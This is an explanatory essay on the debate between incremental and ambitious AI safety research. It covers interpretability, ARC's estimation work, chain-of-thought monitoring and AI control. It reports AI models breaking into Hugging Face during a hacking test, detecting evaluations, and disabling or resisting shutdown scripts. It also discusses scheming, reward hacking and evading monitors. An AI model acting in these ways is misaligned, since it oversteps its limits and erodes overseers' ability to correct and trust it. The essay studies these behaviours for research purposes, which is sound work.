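# Incremental or ambitious work in AI safety research, and how institutions shape the choice

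## What separates incremental from ambitious safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers, found that the field covers many risks at every stage of a system's life. The dispute over incremental and ambitious work mostly concerns one of them, misalignment. An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense given by Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, when its actions stay consistent with what people want and intend. In one case of misalignment, models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated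 research*, the models were focused on solving the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

AI safety researchers take several approaches. Some run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them, and agent foundations researchers look for a mathematical account of what it is to have goals and reason about the world. The field also includes forecasters, policy researchers and campaigners, many of whom never work directly with models.

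*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical safety research and about 500 on non-technical work. The technical list includes frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (Anthropic with 40 people, Google DeepMind with 30, OpenAI with 15), non-profits such as METR, which evaluates models and has 31 people, and university groups of roughly three to twenty people each. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, is the largest entry, with 50. The author consulted staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation, and acknowledged that the company figures may be too low.

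The business intelligence firm Glass.ai used a much wider definition, which included security staff and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own, and xAI did not reply. The companies' share of the field is therefore not known precisely. Their influence is probably larger than their headcount suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that universities publish more papers on generative AI, but company papers on safety and reliability draw more citations in total.

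### Two labels, five questions

Incremental research aims for a limited improvement in the safety of existing AI systems or their near successors, and it usually shows results within months. Ambitious research aims to solve a fundamental problem. Success would greatly improve people's ability to understand or direct AI, but there is a substantial chance that the work will yield nothing.

Dan Braun, a safety researcher, wishes his typical colleague took on harder problems, and he blames jobs and funding for the shortage of ambitious work. He calls researchers ambitious if they try to solve fundamental problems whose solution would bring a step change in how well people can control or guide AI. His examples are some mechanistic interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations, and Steven Byrnes's work on the safety of brain-like AI. Work in these fields can still be incremental,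 in his view, as when an interpretability researcher applies an existing tool to a new problem or improves the tool slightly. He also distinguishes ambition from sacrifice, since someone can give up a large salary to do incremental work.

Even with a definition like this, people disagree about particular projects. One commenter told Braun that colleagues use "ambitious interp" for things he does not find very ambitious. People disagree partly because the two labels combine five questions, and a project can be ambitious on some and incremental on the rest.

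The most obvious difference is how much of the problem the work aims to solve. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* describes hypothetical interpretability research that ends in a guarantee, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Such a guarantee would solve a large part of the alignment problem, while a detector that catches one kind of lie in one model would solve a small part.

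Ambitious projects are also usually less likely to succeed, but small projects fail too. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post explaining why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team had predicted that a detector built on one of the field's favourite tools would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors do. This limited, testable prediction turned out to be mostly false.

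How soon a project pays off is another separate matter, and people often confuse it with how soon its researchers get feedback. A project that takes a decade to pay off can still give its researchers something to check every month. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values the next two to five. But it would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps.

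The fourth question is whether the method is closer to engineering or science. An engineering-type approach tries to make models more aligned by using techniques that may work even if no one has a principled explanation of why. A science-type approach could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Researchers at Anthropic took a clear engineering-type approach after they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often detect that it was being tested. They suppressed this detection by subtracting a single pattern from the model's internal activity, with a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes a great deal of academic work that most people would call science.

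The last question is whether anyone could recognise that a method works before trusting a dangerous system to it. A good test score does not settle this. Singh notes that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant safety problem remains. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

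### Ngo's three categories

The distinction between engineering-type and science-type work comes from Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who commented on the Google DeepMind post. Before using those terms, he wrote that a generation of safety researchers had ended up with a "very marginalist mindset". His examples were evaluations, scenarios of how AI might develop, deliberately built models of misalignment, forecasting, frightening demonstrations, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and policy efforts such as the Californian bill SB-1047. He said large parts of the field were not even aspiring to solve misalignment.

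Shah objected that many people think they can reduce risk substantially by just such means, and listed technical work that he thought could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo then said that "marginalist" had probably been a mistake, because it ran together two different things that he was sceptical of. He sorted the field again:

- Work that pays off mainly in political outcomes. The people doing it are no longer trying to make models more aligned. They are trying, for example, to give politicians or company leaders better evidence of danger.
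- Engineering-type work, which does try to make models more aligned.
- Science-type work, which Ngo wants more of. He offers two signs of it: it could help people understand something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, they will know in advance. He says that he used not to care about the second sign.

Everything on Ngo's original list went into the political category. Nearly everything on Shah's list went into the engineering category, including AI control and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One word had covered two different complaints. Ngo faults the political work for having a goal other than alignment, and the engineering work for how it pursues alignment.

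The new scheme is also difficult to apply, because the same technique can fall into more than one category. Ngo thinks most of the methods Shah named have versions that would count as science-type, though people mostly do the engineering versions. A project's purpose can also change over time. Research on how to stop models behaving differently under test could become one stage in a process for fixing misaligned models, or a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians.

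The political category also fits badly on a scale from incremental to ambitious. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios were on Ngo's list, replied that it is a "type error" to call forecasting marginalist, and that his group's plans are meant to solve approximately all the problems at once. Ngo conceded that the word was confusing, but in politics he still reserves "ambitious" for attempts to change the political system itself rather than to get something out of it. By that standard, a plan that covers every known problem may still not count as ambitious. They disagree about how much a project must aim to change (the first of the five questions), and technical categories cannot settle that.

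### Marginal impact and marginal improvement

Another problem with "marginalist" was its ambiguity, which still causes some confusion in the dispute. In ordinary speech a marginal improvement is a small one, but in economics a marginal effect is the effect of one more unit of something, such as a researcher or a year of work, and it can be any size. Google DeepMind uses the economic sense when it argues that the "marginal interpretability researcher" should move towards tasks that bear on safety. This claim about where the next person should go is compatible with thinking that ambitious work is valuable, and the team does say that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity.

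An example with invented numbers shows how much the two senses can differ. A researcher's marginal impact is Δp × V, where V is how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if a line of research succeeded, and Δp is the increase in its chance of success when that researcher joins. In an ambitious field, success would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and one more researcher raises the chance of success from 2.0% to 2.1%. The marginal impact is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 percentage points. The same person could instead improve a detector, with an 80% chance of cutting the risk by 0.005 points, for a marginal impact of 0.004 points. The ambitious field is then 2.5 times better, although the researcher will very probably see no breakthrough. If the field is crowded and the newcomer raises the chance only from 2.00% to 2.02%, the marginal impact falls to 0.002 points, and the detector is twice as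 good.

Weighing consequences can lead someone to favour ambitious work as well as incremental work. People who confuse the two senses of "marginal" miss this because they take "do the work with the highest marginal impact" to mean "make marginal improvements". Braun, who favours ambitious work, also compares expected values. He told a critic of his view that they probably disagree about the gap in expected value between ambitious and incremental work, which he guesses is larger than the critic does. They could agree on how to calculate expected value and still disagree about the estimates that go into it.

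Ngo has a deeper doubt. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and he asks his readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If he is right, nobody can estimate V for the projects that matter most, and researchers who insist on estimating it will tend to choose other projects. This is a serious objection to relying on the estimates, but it does not show that a project's marginal impact matches the size of the improvement it aims for.

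### Three projects on the five questions

The definitions should be able to classify real kinds of work, including hard cases. The first example is a small refinement of the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool. Researchers train this extra network to break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to a recognisable concept. A refinement might make the features reproduce the original activity slightly more accurately.

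By comparison, a mathematical theory of how neural networks generalise (how they behave on inputs unlike those in their training data) might let people predict what a model will do in situations that nobody can test.

The last project is a system that a company deploys to monitor all its internal use of AI. Software reads what the company's AI agents write and do, and passes anything suspicious to a human reviewer.

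| | Refined sparse autoencoder | Theory of generalisation | Company-wide monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much of the problem does it aim to solve? | Very little | A large part | A limited part: catching bad behaviour |
| How uncertain is the payoff? | Low for the accuracy score, high for safety | Very high | Fairly low for today's models |
| How soon does it come? | Months | Years, perhaps never | Months |
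| Engineering-type or science-type? | Mostly engineering | Science | Engineering |
| Could anyone recognise success in advance? | No | In principle, yes | Only in part |

The refinement is incremental, as Braun also says. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that scored better on accuracy, but could not say what the better scores meant. A perfect reproduction of a model's internal states would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much error was tolerable or how to judge from a given error what the tool could do. So a project can be nearly certain to succeed by its own measure while its value for safety remains unclear. The team had originally studied the tool for an ambitious reason, hoping to make any internal state of a model readable. Small steps in a programme serve its larger aim only if someone can explain how they add up to it.

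The theory of generalisation counts as ambitious on all five questions, with a caveat about the last. Success would be recognisable in advance because researchers could check the theory's predictions on existing networks before relying on it for a more dangerous one. They would still have to show that its assumptions held for the new system. They might learn very little about a commercial model from a proof about simplified networks, and Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell which findings will carry over if future AI differs a lot from today's.

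Monitoring is the project most likely to be mistaken for ambitious research, because it is so big. Engineers have to connect the monitor to every tool the agents use, reviewers have to read the alerts, and the whole company has to put up with the delays. But effort is a poor guide to ambition. The discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contrasts the roughly 400,000 people of the Apollo programme with the one person, Newton, who found the law of universal gravitation. The monitor is incremental because it leaves the model as misaligned as before. The company can measure how well it works by having a model deliberately attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches, but this does not show that it would catch a more capable model. Despite its limited aim, the monitor may still matter a great deal. Shah listed chain-of-thought monitoring among the work that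 could make the difference between a catastrophe and none, and a monitor could do so by catching the right model at the right moment.

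## Can small improvements make advanced AI safe, or is a breakthrough needed?

Shah made his claim about chain-of-thought monitoring in December 2025, in an exchange with Ngo under the Google DeepMind post. Ngo doubts that small improvements reliably make advanced AI safer, while Shah thinks that together they reduce the risk substantially. Both wrote quickly, and Ngo said afterwards that each had pushed the other towards an extreme. Ngo had written that everyone seemed to have given up, and Shah had taken him to mean that everyone dies unless researchers first understand intelligence from first principles. Ngo softened his phrase and denied holding the view Shah had attributed to him.

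### The argument between Ngo and Shah

With his later corrections, Ngo's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the field works towards political outcomes rather than alignment.
2. Most of the people who are trying use engineering-type approaches.
3. People have to be attempting something principled for their contribution to be robustly positive.
4. Engineering-type work may still reduce risk, but only if people get lucky, and the attempt can easily do harm.

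He concludes that more researchers should take science-type approaches. Shah argues for the opposite emphasis:

1. The vast majority of progress in the world comes from engineering-type work.
2. Anyone who thinks that such work could be enough should therefore lean towards it.
3. It could be enough, through monitoring, AI control and several other methods, even if nobody can know that in advance.
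4. Any of this work might backfire, as almost any action might, but as a whole it substantially reduces the expected risk.

Several of Shah's examples come from his own team at Google DeepMind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes one of them, a training method called MONA. It rewards an AI for steps whose long-term benefits an overseer can recognise and forecast, and ignores later outcomes. The AI then has no incentive to set up a cheat that would benefit it several steps later, even one the overseer would have missed.

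Ngo's argument depends mostly on his third premise, which he applies severely. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. He cannot tell, even on average, whether the rest helps, harms or has no net effect. The rest includes evaluations, almost all governance work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to give answers that people prefer.

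Shah saw two ways to read this. Ngo might think that nobody knows whether engineering-type work helps, and so count its expected benefit as zero. Or he might think that people should avoid actions that could backfire, even if they do good on average. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 20% chance of raising it by one. On average, it cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Someone who cares about the average would go ahead, but someone who insists on reliability might refuse, and no further facts about AI would resolve their disagreement.

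Ngo did not quite choose between these readings. He said that he and Shah probably agree that no single technique makes reliable progress, but that he is more willing to say the same about a broad group of people pursuing such techniques. Shah answered that any community in AI safety, including the scientific ones, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he granted that the scientific ones are less likely to do harm. If a 10% chance of harm makes work unreliable, then almost nothing in the field is reliable, so Ngo must be using a different standard, but he never says how much reliability he wants.

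Shah's first premise, that most progress comes from "engineering", is also weaker than it looks. "Engineering" here includes so much academic science that most researchers do it, so it would account for most progress even if the rest were more productive per person. If 99% of researchers did engineering and produced 95% of the progress, each of the others would have contributed about five times as much. The premise does show that a field can get a long way without a fundamental theory, which Ngo doesn't deny.

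Ngo also presses the point because he is concerned about the next generation of researchers. He says some older researchers have given up on understanding intelligence, but they at least know what progress towards it would feel like. He worries that their successors will give up on this goal without ever knowing they could aim for it.

### Shah's logistic success curve

Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He had assumed that Ngo was a pessimist, partly because of Ngo's other writing and partly because Ngo is so doubtful about engineering-type work. Shah thinks such doubt is hard to reconcile with a risk estimate below 50%, because he believes in "logistic success curves" for complex situations.

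A logistic curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. Shah gave no equation, but the standard one is

P = 1/(1 + e^−s)

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and s is the total safety effort that counts, on a scale where zero means even odds. A small addition to s raises P by about P × (1 − P) times that addition, so it achieves most when P is 50%.

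The numbers below are invented. The small step adds 0.1 to s for certain. The gamble has a 5% chance of adding 2 and otherwise adds nothing, so it also adds 0.1 on average.

| Chance of success now | s | Gain from the small step | Average gain from the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −3.89 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 30% | −0.85 | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
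| 98% | 3.89 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The small step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.5%. If the chance starts at 2%, the gain is less than a tenth as large. But small steps keep most of their value unless pessimism is extreme. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 70% likely should still expect a small step to add 2.1 percentage points. The gamble is better than the small step when the odds are poor, and at 2% it is nearly three times as good. This fits Shah's remark that people usually justify high-variance strategies, such as the one he attributes to Ngo, by citing a high probability of doom.

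Other writers had used the curve before. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of it, so every improvement helps the odds. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, whose author is married to Anthropic's president, starts from a similar picture. It argues that people need a plan if they will fail by default and have to achieve several unlikely things to succeed. The author doesn't think AI is like that, and prefers a playbook, which is a set of measures where some progress on any one helps and more progress helps more, even if people neglect the others.

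Shah allows for exceptions, such as when the world is either almost certainly fine or almost certainly lost and nobody knows which. Suppose there is a 70% chance that s is 6, where success is 99.75% likely, and a 30% chance that s is −6, where success is 0.25% likely. The overall chance of success is about 70%, which looks like the steep part of the curve. Yet adding 0.1 to s raises it by only about 0.02 percentage points, because success is already nearly certain in the good case and a small step barely changes the odds in the bad one. The same step would add 2.1 points if a single value of s gave the 70% chance. A breakthrough that added 6 to s would raise the chance of success in the bad case to 50%, adding about 15 points overall.

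Shah considers this view exotic. It may be less exotic than he thinks, since the *Playbook* considers it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI is trivial, and also plausible that it is fiendishly hard. The *Playbook* still favours small steps, because modest progress would decide the outcome in some cases between these extremes. The value of small steps depends on how likely those cases are.

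He mentions two more exceptions. The odds may look terrible today, but with plenty of time left to do the necessary science. Or people may barely be able to tell which changes are improvements, which is close to what Ngo says about most of the field. When the odds are even, a project that is as likely to subtract 0.1 from s as to add it gains nothing on average. The curve cannot settle the argument because s includes only effort that counts, and Ngo doubts that most engineering-type work does.

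### Arguments for ambitious work

If a few discoveries produce most of a field's value and nobody can identify them beforehand, the typical project is a poor guide to how much the field could gain. Ngo thinks that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity. But his examples, Newton and Darwin, are people whose curiosity happened to lead to major discoveries, and even Newton spent years on alchemy without similar success.

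*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) denies that alignment is missing "one clever idea". It calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions, and expects to find them through many rounds of experiments. The *Playbook* describes one possible breakthrough, a technique that would work on AI far more capable than humans and be cheap enough for any company to adopt, but considers it unlikely to arrive soon. Modest work might also have a large effect, because one convincing observation of a model that had learnt to hide its misbehaviour could change what companies and governments are willing to do. The chance of a rare, large success is a good reason for the field to keep some people on projects that will probably fail, but it does not show which ones to choose.

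Supporters of principled methods also expect them to carry over better to future systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, expects that scaling up modern machine-learning techniques far enough would lead to severe misalignment. It grants that developers might adapt before the results were catastrophic, but thinks that having scalable methods ready in advance would be less risky. Future AI may also be a different technology. Research on the quirks of language models might then be of no use, just as research on the properties of hydrogen would have made airships safer but done nothing for aeroplanes.

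Shah concedes much of this. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that the success of alignment methods on current systems is little evidence about the problems that first worried him. Those problems involve AIs whose arguments people struggle to follow, and AIs that reason in an alien way people cannot monitor. Current models mostly do not pose these problems yet.

But a method that works on current models may not need to carry over to far more capable ones. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to work on more conceptual approaches, which it thought could scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It avoided the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now thinks that alignment progress on current models will probably transfer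 to the models that will substantially speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and does not wait until it knows how to align a superintelligence.

Principled methods can have trouble carrying over too: some of ARC's clearest results concern networks with random weights, which no company deploys.

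Ngo doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of a breakthrough, so he also objects when people ask for a theory of change, the steps by which a piece of research would reduce risk. He is equally sceptical of requiring work to produce results within ten years.

One commenter replied that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger. The commenter added that people who follow their interests without thinking about strategy could increase that danger, even if they work in AI safety. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers really were trying to understand cognition, and that with deep learning the field set this aim aside in favour of scores that outsiders can easily evaluate. He admitted that it is easy to fit such an explanation to events afterwards. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a similar history and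 adds that the early scientists failed to find a working theory of cognition. Their failure is awkward for Ngo's side because engineers then built powerful AI without such a theory. But the engineers still cannot explain how their systems think, which is what worries his side.

ARC's experience suggests that an ambitious project can have a theory of change and benefit from it. Neyman (*ARC progress update*, 2025) reported that the organisation was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of this to a new goal that was more concrete than the old ones and more directly tied to useful applications. Ambitious work does not always need to be driven by undirected curiosity, though some discoveries may well come only that way.

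Shah did broadly accept one argument for principled work, another commenter's suggestion that looking for principled approaches often generates more ideas than looking for the easiest fix that gets most of the benefit, even if no single breakthrough ever solves alignment. The commenter thought that the field had probably focused too much on principled approaches in the past, and that the current generation might be focusing on them too little.

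### What ambitious research has produced

In April 2026, a researcher who had helped propose responsible scaling policies (company rules that tie AI development to safety test results) compared the state of the field with the hopes of 2024 and concluded that ambitious technical research had largely not succeeded. The researcher's examples outside interpretability were ARC's work on heuristic arguments, singular learning theory, and AI scientists that are not agents. People were still working on all three, the researcher wrote, but none had been a massive success. This is one person's judgement in a post written very quickly, and the three agendas had reached quite different stages.

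ARC has published the most detailed plan. It relies on heuristic arguments, which use a neural network's structure to estimate what the network will do, without the certainty of a proof. Such estimates would be most useful for rare disasters. Suppose a model would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, but an estimate based on the model's inner workings might reveal the danger. ARC hopes to build an estimator that is reliable even for a deceptive model. Developers would then keep training the model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour was acceptably low.

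The more concrete goal Neyman describes is to beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. It rests on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some way of reasoning gives an estimate at least as good as one from sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a success on a simple case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer feeds the next. The researchers gave the network random weights and tried to estimate its average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. The usual method is sampling, which means running many inputs through the network and averaging the outputs. ARC's method doesn't run the network at all, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling,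 both in theory and in practice. ARC has also developed fairly general methods for problems that can be written as averages of random products. It then opened a contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

This work is still far from a safety method. A network with random weights has learnt nothing, so it has no goals or concealed behaviour, while the danger comes from what a model learns in training. But very few people have tried to close this gap. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a 2025 survey of safety research, estimates that the agenda had between one and ten full-time staff. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" on the core difficulties in alignment and expects the organisation to grow rapidly. ARC has made measurable progress by its own standard but has not yet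 shown that the standard leads to safer models.

Singular learning theory describes mathematically how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns. Researchers have used it to follow the stages of small language models' development during training. It belongs to a wider body of theory that has made the success of deep learning less mysterious than it was some years ago. Safety researchers may come to depend on this work, but it does not give a company a method for making a particular model safe.

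An AI scientist that is not an agent would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world, and people might use it to check the plans of AI systems that do pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero to build one in June 2025, less than a year before the verdict of April 2026.

Three agendas have had no large success, but this is weak evidence about whether ambitious work is worthwhile. If each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding in this period, all three would fail 73% of the time. Supporters of ambitious work should therefore have expected this result about as much as sceptics did. It would count against the view that a breakthrough was likely by 2026.

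### How much incremental work has improved deployed models

The researcher who judged ambitious work disappointing was more positive about ordinary methods. *Have we already lost?* (2026) counts it as good news that "wing-it style" alignment and control had kept working in more capable models than some people expected. Models were still fairly bad at acting covertly without much prompting. The chains of thought of OpenAI's models, at least, remained relatively honest and useful for monitoring. Nobody had seen a model coherently pursue a goal of its own or deliberately sabotage a company's work. The author warned that the methods might not work on later systems.

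*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* took a similar view in March 2026. As models became more capable, they also became more aligned on several measures, including how closely they followed written specifications for their behavior, but the stakes rose faster. Developers had not solved dishonesty or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its designers did not intend, and people could still deliberately bypass a model's safeguards. The graphs show the author's intuitions, not measured data.

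One of those intuitions now looks less certain. The author saw no very significant scheming or collusion between models, and considered this perhaps the most important good news because it let companies use models to monitor other models. Four months later, many OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking power, but a company that relies on AI monitors has to worry about agents that cooperate for any unapproved purpose.

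*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that companies control their public models fairly successfully with layers of guardrails, but that the underlying models are not aligned by default. If so, some of the good behaviour seen in deployed products comes from better containment rather than better alignment, and would disappear with a model that could get past the guardrails.

Shah and Farquhar's account of chain-of-thought monitoring gives a clearer idea of what incremental work can achieve. They say the prevailing opinion two years earlier was that monitoring was useless because a model's written reasoning often fails to match how it reached its answer. Their team noticed that the mismatch tends to occur on easy tasks, which the model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the written reasoning to get the right answer, so a monitor should find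 useful information there. The team tested this and found that models that needed to reason in writing struggled to evade monitors.

The team believes its work helped persuade the industry to keep chains of thought readable, though many other groups argued for the same thing. Monitoring fails if future models reason internally in a form that people cannot read. The team has built a measure of how much reasoning a new design could hide in this way, and expects to rely on AI control if monitoring stops working. This practical safeguard is limited, but it comes with a general argument about when it will work, which provides some of the advance knowledge that Ngo wants from science.

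Incremental work therefore has a better record on current models than ambitious work, as both sides would expect. It is less clear how far this record applies to future models. One reader of *Have we already lost?* objected that the absence of scheming in 2026 was consistent with Kokotajlo's forecasts, in which models start to scheme only at a later stage. If optimists and pessimists both expected today's models to behave fairly well, that behavior is weak evidence for either view.

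### How hard is alignment?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the possible difficulty of AI safety as a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. P vs NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too.

One writer used language models to estimate roughly how much work has gone into the problems on this scale. By this estimate, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than 3 million. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P vs NP, without solving it. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The estimates are too rough to show which of these problems alignment most resembles, but they illustrate how the possibilities differ. If alignment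 resembles steam engines or Apollo, thousands of people making limited improvements can eventually solve it. If it resembles P vs NP, more of the same work will not help, and the field needs an idea that few people are looking for or that nobody has had.

The writer doubts that alignment is like P vs NP, a problem that needs a breakthrough, because safety in most fields comes from adding layers of precautions and fixing the gaps in them. But steam engines also needed some fundamental science. Inspectors checked boilers and engineers improved valves while physicists worked out thermodynamics, and the engineers would have struggled to do their job well without it. A hard problem may need both incremental improvements and fundamental research.

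A person's estimate of the danger does not determine whether they prefer incremental or ambitious work. Ngo observed that he and Kokotajlo hold opposite and equally unusual combinations of views. Ngo thinks that catastrophe is less likely than not and that small steps do not reliably help. Kokotajlo thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but told Ngo that a change of chief executive at one AI company could move his estimate by ten percentage points or more. Ngo thinks many readers of LessWrong, an internet forum where safety researchers debate, are pessimistic about both the chance of catastrophe and the value of small steps, and that Shah is optimistic about both.

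Ngo was already optimistic in late 2021, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment at length (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Shah remembered Ngo as arguing against Yudkowsky, who was more pessimistic. Ngo and Shah disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether it shrinks gradually as people improve their methods.

Shah expects small improvements to be enough, for reasons he gave in an 80,000 Hours interview. He has not seen a convincing argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thinks companies may well accidentally train models to cheat, but will probably train them on tasks that last a week or a month at most. A model would then naturally learn to get a high score within that time, whereas taking over the world only makes sense for an AI with much longer-term goals. Shah accepts that habits learnt on short tasks might turn into such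 goals, and he works on the problem because he cannot rule it out.

He also thinks that researchers will foresee many of the problems and can start on the underlying difficulties now, such as how to oversee an AI that knows more than its overseers. A misaligned AI could make this harder by behaving well until it was powerful enough to succeed. Safety methods would then have to work in conditions that researchers had never been able to test. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge a similar limit in their own evaluations, which give a model realistic chances to commit sabotage. They hope these evaluations will catch early schemers but doubt that they would catch very competent ones.

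Reed (2026) interviewed the researcher behind Resolution, a new non-profit pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets. The researcher thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If he is right, methods that improved steadily until then could stop working soon afterward.

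Shah identified much the same disagreement years earlier in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He was optimistic because he expected people to see problems in advance and thought nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He suspected that he and the pessimists disagreed about whether machine-learning researchers would really solve those problems or would apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale", but he did not know why people's intuitions about this differed.

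## What happened when interpretability researchers lowered their aims?

Intuitions about breakthroughs and quick fixes are hard to test because few researchers have seriously tried both and explained what they learnt, but Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has. Its leader, Neel Nanda, helped found the field, which grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead". In December 2025 his team announced that over the past year it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Within days, a researcher at OpenAI published a defence of the older goal.

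### What complete reverse-engineering would involve

Anyone who has a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can calculate exactly how the model will respond to a text, but the calculation doesn't explain why. Reverse-engineering a network is like working out how a program works from its machine code, without the source code. A complete account would identify every concept the network represents and every step by which it combines those concepts into an answer. Researchers could then explain any output and check whether a harmless-looking answer came from honest reasoning or from a plan to deceive.

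Individual neurons are a poor place to start interpreting a network, because the network seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

They hoped that sparse autoencoders would untangle it. If x is the list of numbers describing a network's activity at one point, the autoencoder learns to approximate it as

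x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that is meant to represent one concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is active. There are many more directions than numbers in x, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given word. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name the concept. If the approximation were exact and every direction had a clear meaning, they could read any internal state as a short list of concepts. They would still have to work out how the network computes one state from another, but they would know which concepts the computation involved.

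### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The team mostly judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced x with a limited number of active directions. One way to score this is to substitute the approximation for x in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The scores improved, but Google DeepMind says its researchers learnt little in the first six months about whether the tool could make any internal state readable. Some error also remained, and it was not just noise, because larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in it.

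The team learnt more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Its prediction about how detectors would handle unfamiliar data mostly failed, and results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something it knows. Another group, however, found that sparse autoencoders gave better detectors of personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

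But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. They revealed features that track whether a model knows any facts about a person or place, and they helped researchers extract a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset of examples. The team cut back its work on the tool because the benefits did not justify so much of the field's effort.

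Simpler methods also did surprisingly well. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems after being warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Without looking inside the network, the researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, since the model could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation may not cover every model, since another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

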